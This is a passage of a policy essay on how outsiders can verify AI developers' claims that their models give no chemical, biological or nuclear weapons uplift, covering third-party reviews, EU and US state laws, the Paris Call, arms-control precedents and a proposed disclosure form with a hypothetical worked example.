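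A verifier would have less outside evidence for a weapons finding than for a finding about research automation. Researchers would probably notice and discuss a model that automated a whole field, but someone planning an attack would try to keep quiet. Months of public use also provide little evidence about a model without safeguards, because the public uses the version that has them.

METR disclosed the limits on its independence. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could request redactions, though METR could have disclosed that they were made. Anthropic requested none, but it could also have vetoed publication of the whole review. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

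METR also wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as METR received it and one that allows for corrections Anthropic intended to make. METR dropped two criticisms from the second version, including the one about the miscounted answer, and recommends reading the first version. This is the better practice, because a developer that corrects every mistake before the review comes out will look more careful than it was.

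METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research, which METR did review, as very low, and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". METR's review therefore covered one of Anthropic's more confident judgements but not the one Anthropic was least sure about.

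### SecureBio's tests and reviews

SecureBio has done the most visible outside work on biology, both reading developers' evidence and testing models itself. It has reviewed a recent Anthropic risk report. Anthropic published its case for Mythos 5.1 without any third-party check on the model's chemical and biological abilities, and the outside reviewers who examined that case cited SecureBio's review as an example of the minimum a company should arrange. In their view, an assessor should get all the unpublished data behind a risk decision, receive answers to follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion. None of this requires access to the model, so a developer could arrange it for every major release.

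SecureBio has published its rules for testing new models, many of which come from a standard it helped write with other evaluators. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, and another without filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received, and it must state in its public report if its access was too limited to support a judgement. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot have results removed for being unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

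SecureBio keeps some test questions entirely to itself and regularly checks whether models do worse on those than on the ones it has shared. The companies it assesses receive only overall scores, so they cannot work out which questions to train for. When a developer writes and marks its own private test, readers have to trust the developer at every step. SecureBio's private tests also require trust, but SecureBio doesn't sell the models it tests.

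Payment makes it harder to trust a verifier. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no money for others. It discloses which, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. Even without such funding, a verifier may hesitate to publish a harsh report if it hopes the same company will invite it back, since the company can easily choose another verifier next time. Anthropic's policy tries to address this by excluding outside reviewers whose revenue and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

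Short deadlines are a more ordinary problem for outside testers. SecureBio had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the biological filters off. The model beat the human experts on all of SecureBio's question sets, and its results on longer, multi-step tasks were strong but less conclusive. A week is enough to run automated questions several times, but it is far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which lasted eight weeks. A pre-release test of this length therefore can't support a negative finding about what people would achieve with the model.

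A developer that writes the only summary of an outside test can choose which findings to mention. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers SecureBio's tests in less than a page. SecureBio also published its own report, which it prefers to do so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

An evaluator can report a hazardous result without revealing the method, as SecureBio did in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The summary says that a version of the model found a way past certain systems for screening DNA orders, and that the approach would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice. Readers learn that the ability exists and roughly how much it matters, and they do not need the method to understand that this is not a clean negative result.

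### Government institutes and nuclear secrets

Government testers can draw on intelligence about real attackers that companies and non-profit groups mostly cannot see, but they have published little about particular models. In May 2024, the UK's AI institute reported that several of the five models it tested answered its more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. It identified the models only by colour, so readers could not connect scores to products.

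The British and American institutes were more open about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 later that year. They named the models, described the biology tests and gave scores. They also cautioned that their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet were preliminary because they had limited time and resources. These reports are closer to what an outsider needs, but the institutes tested at the companies' invitation, and scores on biology questions are not enough to judge uplift.

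Developers can also report government test results in their own documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a short section on biology tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such a section would be more useful if the agency also publicly confirmed that the summary was fair, because a company might describe a mixed result more favourably than the testers would.

Public institutes have also worked on common methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, produced the NAAIMES advice on elicitation. It has refocused on the science of testing and writes some of its guidance for third-party evaluators. Better methods should make independent tests easier to compare, but they do not give the public any particular model's results.

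Nuclear testing involves the most secrecy. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that it did not run its own tests for nuclear and radiological risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, ran them under a formal partnership. Anthropic did not publish the results, and it could not fully check the finding itself because the agency gave it only general measures and guidance.

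There are good reasons to withhold details of nuclear weapons evaluations. US law restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, even when a private person works it out independently. An official who marks an answer about weapon design as correct has confirmed a secret, so the marking is as sensitive as the answer. OpenAI instead tested o1 on unclassified questions, and acknowledged that this limited what it could assess and that a full evaluation would need the help of the US Department of Energy.

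Readers can therefore learn very little from a negative finding about nuclear weapons, whether or not the test was classified. They can examine the method of an unclassified test, but it leaves out important steps, and they cannot check the method of a classified test, even if it is excellent. An agency could still publish the test date, the model version, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how many specialists took part. It would have to publish the same facts after every test, because if it published a verdict only when it found no uplift, people could use the missing verdicts to work out which models were worth stealing.

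### Who can demand a review

Nearly all the outside checks described here happened because a developer agreed to them. Some companies have started to write such reviews into their own policies, separately from any legal duties. Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

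Neither condition concerns weapons directly. If a model had not crossed the research threshold, Anthropic could redact most of its evidence that the model falls below CB-2, and its policy would not require external review of that evidence. The policy also applies external review to risk reports, which come out every three to six months, and not to the system cards that accompany new models. A model could therefore be on sale for months before a reviewer read the case for its safety.

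The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors, has also been able to request an external review of a risk report since April 2026. Under the current policy it can ask for a review of particular sections, so it could request one of the biological claims alone. The Trust also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there.

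If a review takes place, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions were justified. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic. As written, this is stronger than METR's arrangement because Anthropic has no general veto over what they publish. But the reviewers get less time than METR, which spent 52 days on a single section.

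The Next Web reported that the Trust had not requested a review by the time Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least request one for the next report. The Trust can also ask for a private review, in which case the public might not learn the findings. The Trust's new power to request reviews would be more convincing if the Trust used it once, publicly, on the novel weapons section, where Anthropic has admitted the most doubt.

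Employees provide another check. Anthropic promises to share complete risk reports with at least 200 of its staff, who can complain anonymously if the public version is misleading. Until July, its policy was to share the complete reports with all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it narrowed access because some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. That is reasonable, but fewer people can now notice a misleading omission.

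### What the documents may leave out

A verifier can confirm that a report matches the evidence provided, but can't easily tell whether there was other evidence, and sometimes the developer doesn't know either. For example, from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse did not run on the platforms that outside contractors used to give feedback on its models. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have revealed the problem.

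Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was still open, and the report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. The company later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also thought that similar problems had become more likely. A verifier who had read every document behind the February report could honestly have attested that it was accurate. To find the gap, the verifier would have had to ask for a list of every way to reach a model without its filters and check that list against the company's systems.

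The gap concerned safeguards, but a missing test result would be just as hard to notice. A verifier can compare the report with a registered plan and with computing records of how many runs took place. It can also ask employees whether they remember any tests the report omits, and ask a senior person to sign a statement that the report lists every test, so that an omission would be a false statement rather than an oversight. These steps make it harder to hide a bad result, but a determined company could still run a test outside its normal systems.

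When outsiders rerun the tests, readers need to trust the developer less. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), in a technical report on third-party assessments, accepts that outsiders can confirm a developer's claims, use independent methods and add expertise. But it recommends such assessments only "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developer. An outsider with access to the model can check whether the published scores are correct, try a better prompt or a larger token budget, and add questions the developer has never seen. If the outsider gets a much higher score, the negative finding is in doubt, however carefully the developer documented it.

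A second low score, from an outside verifier, only partly confirms the first, because the verifier may have repeated the developer's mistakes, had less time with the model, or tested a version that differed from the released one. Verifiers should disclose the time and resources they spent on eliciting the model's capabilities. If a verifier spent a week on a test where the developer spent two months, its failure to get a higher score adds little evidence.

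A human uplift trial is expensive to repeat, so a verifier has to be involved from the start. One who arrives after the trial can check the data and the marking, but not whether people in the control group had chatbots open on their phones. An early verifier can hold the registered plan, assign people to groups, make unannounced visits, and take its own copy of the results before the developer learns which participants had the model. Active Site had an independent statistician assign its participants, and a developer that wants outsiders to believe a null result could give the other jobs to an independent verifier too.

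## Minimum disclosure under an international agreement

Developers can choose whether to give a verifier access from the start, so one may do it while its competitors don't. Governments could require all of them to do it. Several laws and international commitments already require developers to disclose some information about their safety tests, but outsiders still see little of the evidence behind a finding of no uplift.

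### Model reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The Act still covers any systemic-risk models of theirs that reach the EU market, but they would have to show compliance another way.

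The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to write a Model Report before releasing a model and send it to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. It must include all test results relevant to those risks and explain how the testers ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how its scores compare with people's. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This list is close to an account of what would have changed the conclusion, which no company published in spring 2025.

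The company must add at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples may not reveal a mistake. If a developer wrongly counted 10 of 200 answers as failures, five random answers would include at least one of them only about 23% of the time. The AI Office can request more samples, so it could check further if it suspected a problem.

The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release, without redactions except those required by national security law. The public gets only a summary with high-level results, and the company publishes it only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk.

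Unless an exemption applies, an independent outside evaluator must also test the model. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests, whereas SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The company then needs no outside evaluator and does not have to publish a summary. A model released before the Code can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment, provided the company has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A negative finding could therefore rest on a comparison with a model that nobody had tested to the Code's standard.

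The Code does not require a company to register its plan or to state how large an effect its tests could have missed. Samwald and colleagues mention statistical power only as one example of how a company might show that a test is sound.

Enforcement has barely begun. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

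Civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament have sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like evaluation results.

### Public summaries in California and New York

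California relies more on publication. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When they release a new frontier model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

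The law does not specify how detailed these summaries must be. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had tested for weapons uplift and found the risk low, without giving any figures. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. If it materially changes its safety framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public can therefore find out why a company reworded a threshold, but not what the finding would have been under the old wording.

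The definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes information publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. The baseline is therefore AI-free, so a company can't excuse its model on the ground that a rival's chatbot would give the same answers.

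New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and nearly the same public summaries. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. But New York's law provides no enforcement of that ban, so a false claim that a model gives no weapons uplift would break the law without exposing the company to a fine under that provision.

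### Voluntary commitments and a developer's proposal

The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries started in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The questions concern general practices, so a company can complete the questionnaire without giving any model's test results. The OECD does not verify the answers.

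The Paris Call of November 9, 2026 comes closer to a standard for negative findings. Its signatories promise to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the Prime Minister of Canada, lists six states and ten companies on the day of signing. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

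The signatories did not define the format or the word "non-sensitive", and they set no deadline. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth. Still, nine governments have accepted that evaluation findings should come in a common format, and someone now has to decide what it should contain.

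| | Who reports | Who receives it | Evidence required for a negative finding | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code | Developers of the most capable models | AI Office in full, the public in summary | All relevant results, the methods and random samples | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or restricted access |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above the computing and revenue limits | The public | A summary | Up to $1 million per violation |
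| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers above the same limits | The public | A summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Hiroshima framework | Volunteers | The OECD, which publishes the answers | None for any particular model | None |
| Paris Call | Signatories | A planned public repository | "Non-sensitive" findings | None |

Anthropic (2026) has proposed going further than the American state laws. In June it published a framework, written mainly for the US federal government, that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. It would apply only to developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, detailed enough that a reader would reach a similar overall conclusion to someone who had seen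 everything. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, test the most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's main claims.

Anthropic also proposes that the government address "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient evaluator. An agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and the company's global revenue. These proposals are much stricter than Anthropic's own policy, which requires a full external review only in narrow circumstances.

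The proposal covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, but not chemical or nuclear weapons. A company would have to publish a system card only for a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in a covered area, or that had materially weaker safeguards. If it concluded that a new model was no more capable and its safeguards were no weaker, it would not have to publish a system card with the evidence. The six-monthly risk report would cover the model later and in less detail. Anthropic would have these duties itself, but it is also one of the companies best able to afford them.

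### What declarations achieved in arms control

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual returns, known as confidence-building measures, covering matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In most years since then, fewer than half of the members sent a return, though by the early 2020s roughly half of the more than 180 members did. A state can tick "nothing to declare" on the form without offering any evidence.

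The Soviet Union sent returns in the late 1980s while it was running a huge secret biological weapons programme. Russia acknowledged the programme in its 1992 return. Until then, other governments suspected it existed, but the treaty gave nobody the authority to inspect. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

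The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives a new member 30 days to declare its weapons and production sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has about 500 staff, then compare the declaration with what they find. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and by July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all of it. In a typical year before the pandemic, they also visited about 240 of the several thousand industrial sites open to inspection.

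Inspections did not stop states from lying. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2013, but inspectors later found traces of agents it had not declared, and it amended its declaration many times. Libya hid part of its stockpile from inspectors until 2011, when the government that took power in the revolution declared the rest. Any member can demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of another, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another government can damage relations, so a system that relies on accusations may never be used. Routine inspections avoid this problem because they do not imply an accusation.

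A negative finding about an AI model is harder to inspect than a chemical stockpile. An inspector can weigh mustard agent, but to verify that a model lacks an ability, the inspector has to check how hard the developer looked for it. But an inspector with access to the model can repeat a computer-based test in days, which would be a much stronger check than reading the developer's account of it.

### Nine things to disclose

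The following minimum is a synthesis that no government has proposed in this form. It assumes that the agreement has a small secretariat, the treaty body, which receives developers' declarations through their governments. The treaty body would also employ inspectors, who could see the evidence on the developer's premises but not take it away.

Each declaration would give one of three verdicts for each threshold: below it, at or above it, or inconclusive.

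| Item | What the developer states | Reason | Who sees it | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Versions tested, safeguards switched on, and differences from the released version | A test with filters on mostly measures the filters | Public; inspectors can also use the tested versions | Low for the description; theft of an unprotected version would be serious |
| Threshold | Exact wording and date, plus the verdict under any wording it replaced | A verdict can change because the wording did | Public | Low if the threat model stays general |
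| Elicitation | Token budget, tries, staff hours, scores at several budgets, scaffold and fine-tuning | A low score may reflect little effort | Public for figures and general techniques; inspectors for prompts, code and data | Detailed methods could help attackers and competitors |
| Participants and groups | Numbers, backgrounds, hours, pay, dropouts, and what the control group could use | Poor recruitment or a cheating control group can hide uplift | Public for group descriptions; inspectors for anonymised individual records | Loss of privacy in small groups |
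| Registration | Date and digital fingerprint of the plan, and every later change | A developer could otherwise choose the decisive test afterwards | Public for the dates and fingerprint; treaty body for the sealed plan | The plan may describe sensitive tasks |
| Result for each threshold | Estimate, 95% interval, the limit set in advance, and the verdict | "Not significant" can conceal a large effect | Public for figures; inspectors for answers | Low for figures, high for successful answers |
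| All tests run | Every test started, including abandoned ones | A reassuring test may be one of many | Public for the list; treaty body for all results; inspectors for computing records | Withheld results may hint at a model's strengths |
| Verifier | Name, payment, time, access, and any disagreement | Readers need to know who saw the withheld evidence | Public for the signed statement; inspectors for the verifier's file | Low |
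| Lapse date | When the finding expires, and which events would end it sooner | Tools and prompting improve after release | Public | Low |

The EU's Model Reports already cover much of this, so a company that signed the Code would mainly have to add registration, intervals and a full list of tests. The larger change would be that much of what now goes to the AI Office would also go to the public, including staff hours, which the Frontier Model Forum has suggested may be safe to publish.

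The lapse date also follows the Code, which normally requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if, for example, a model gains new tools or a better testing method appears. A lapsed finding would count as inconclusive until the developer renewed it.

### The form filled in

Suppose a company plans to release a model called Tern 3. The company claims that the model falls below a threshold for helping novices with known biological threats, and it must also report on a threshold for expert help with novel ones.

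| Item | Declaration for Tern 3 |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | All tests used a version without filters or refusal training. The released version has both and is otherwise identical. |
| Threshold | Novice: the model raises success at a critical laboratory stage by half or more. Expert: more than 10% of qualified specialists would judge it equal to a leading specialist. Neither wording has changed since the last model. |
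| Elicitation | 1,200 staff hours, 20 tries per question, command line and web access, fine-tuning on biology texts. Scores on 400 troubleshooting questions with 1, 3 and 10 million tokens: 41%, 46% and 47%. Rule-out score: 60%. |
| Participants and groups | 200 biology undergraduates, assigned at random, for eight weeks. The control group had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nine dropped out and count as failures. For the expert threshold, 12 specialists and no control group. |
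| Registration | Plan filed March 3, 2027. One change on March 20, before any results, to replace a faulty question. |
| Result for each threshold | Novice: 60 of 100 succeeded with the model and 55 of 100 without it, a ratio of 1.09 (interval 0.86 to 1.39, limit 1.5). Verdict: below. Expert: none of the 12 judged it equal to a leading specialist, but up to 22% of such specialists might. Verdict: inconclusive. |
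| All tests run | Eleven. Eight have public results, two have results for the treaty body only, and the company abandoned one after a software fault. |
| Verifier | A public institute in another member state, paid from a common fund. It assigned the participants to groups, re-marked 60 answers and disagreed on two. It had 12 weeks. |
| Lapse date | December 14, 2027, six months after release, or earlier if the weights leak or a new tool raises scores on harmless biology tasks by five points. |

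The novice finding holds up fairly well. The model's best score was 47%, with a margin of about five points, so even the top of the range is well below 60%. Scores had almost stopped rising by 10 million tokens. In the laboratory, the whole interval lies below the limit. But the finding covers only one stage, and a reader could reasonably ask how the company chose that stage.

In a typical system card, a company could truthfully write that none of its 12 specialists had judged the model equal to a leading expert, and conclude that the model was below the threshold. On the form, the same evidence is inconclusive because the company had set a limit of 10%. It would have needed the same result from 29 specialists to get under that limit.

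### Checking the declarations

The treaty body's first check would be clerical and would take a few days. If an entry were missing or an interval crossed the limit, the verdict would be inconclusive, whatever the developer had written. The developer would then have to keep the protections that apply to a model at that threshold, so it would gain nothing by omitting an entry. Anthropic already follows a similar rule at its lower threshold.

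Inspectors would then audit declarations chosen at random. They would make the same checks as a good outside verifier, rerun at least one automated test with a larger token budget, and interview testers without managers present.

If inspectors audited one declaration in three, a company that filed a false declaration for one model would have a one-in-three chance of an audit, rising to a 91% chance of at least one if it misreported in the same way on six models. The workload would be manageable, since ten audits a year, each taking four people eight weeks, come to 320 person-weeks, or about seven full-time inspectors. METR spent a similar length of time, 52 days, on one section of an Anthropic report.

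The agreement also needs an institution to host its inspectors. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter described by Uuk urges the EU to support it. NAAIMES, the network of public AI institutes, could write the common form, since the Paris signatories already look to it to make results more comparable. But it was set up to improve testing methods, and inspecting companies would be a very different job.

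### Box-ticking and cost

A developer could fill in every entry for a test that has little to do with making a weapon. Tern 3's developer, for example, might have chosen to test only the laboratory stage where its model was least useful. Stanford Law School's *Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that California's SB 53 aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles for governing AI, and raises the question of whether rules centred on disclosure adequately address catastrophic risk.

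Requiring an interval and a limit deals with tiny trials but not with a badly chosen task. The treaty body could partly address this by keeping a confidential list of stages that hold weapon-makers back and choosing one for each developer. But the specialists who wrote the list could be wrong, and the public could not check their choice.

Companies will also object to the cost and to exposing their secrets. A trial of 200 people on Active Site's schedule of 156 hours each would cost about $870,000 in pay at the $28 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid, plus the cost of the laboratory. The pay would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Competitors would learn little from the figures in the public column, and signatories of the EU's Code already promise to send a regulator their unredacted reports.

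Finding time for trials is harder than paying for them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so an eight-week trial of one model would barely have ended before the next appeared. A company could use a trial of an older model as supporting evidence, but it would have to say so, and the verdict for the newer model would often be inconclusive. Developers will dislike this, but the verdict would accurately describe what they know and would not stop them from releasing the model with protections in place.

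Some governments will not want foreign inspectors reading the results of weapons uplift tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state refuse individual inspectors, and a similar rule would help with tests for biological uplift but not with classified tests for nuclear uplift. A declaration about the classified tests could give only basic facts, such as the date and the model version, so outsiders still could not judge the finding.

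### Small developers and absent states

An agreement that applied to everyone would be a heavy burden for a company with 20 employees. California and New York exempt such companies from their main duties, while the EU lets them submit less detail. But size is a poor guide to danger, since a small company can download a powerful model and train it further on biology. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

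A small developer should therefore have the same form but cheaper ways to complete it. A public institute could test its model for free on a shared set of questions, and if the model scored far below a rule-out score, the developer would need no human trial. If the model scored high, an exemption would be hard to justify, but the developer could still declare "inconclusive" and keep its protections, which would cost much less than a trial. This approach works reasonably well for a company that controls access to its model.

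The objection that the most important states may not take part is harder to answer. The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and for a long time half the members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not submit even a form that nobody checked. Members of the agreement could require a valid declaration before a model is sold in their markets. The EU can already restrict access to models from any country. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, which gave countries with large chemical industries a reason to join.

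Trade rules would not cover a model that a government built for its own use and never sold. No disclosure agreement has a good solution to this, because a state that wanted such a model for a weapons programme would have strong reason to hide it, as the Soviet Union hid its weapons laboratories.

### Open weights and false reports

The lapse date has little effect for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The Paris signatories acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse, but do not commit to any particular response.

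A developer planning an open release could face stricter requirements. It would have to test a version fine-tuned for the worst case, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and look at least a year ahead. It would also have to delay the release after any verdict other than "below", because it could not add protections later. These requirements would reduce the chance of a mistake but would not make one reversible.

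A mistaken finding could also weaken protections for other companies' models. The EU's Code does not require a company to secure a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. If a developer wrongly found an open-weight model harmless and released it, other companies could stop guarding their weaker models, assuming that thieves would gain nothing new.

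Finally, a company can lie by running its worst tests on computers that inspectors don't know about, or by registering a plan after privately seeing the results. Random audits and computing records make it more likely to be caught. Employees may be a better source of evidence, and the Paris signatories promise them confidential channels for raising concerns. A $1 million fine is small next to the revenue from a leading model, so fines should rise with turnover, as they do in the EU and in Anthropic's proposal.

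A specific declaration also makes a lie easier to prove. A company that writes "we found no meaningful uplift" can later claim that it made a reasonable judgement in good faith, which is a defence under California's law. That claim is much harder to make if the company declared 11 tests and its computing records show 14. If a government helps its own company hide those records, inspectors would be in the position they were in with Libya, and might learn the truth only after a change of regime.
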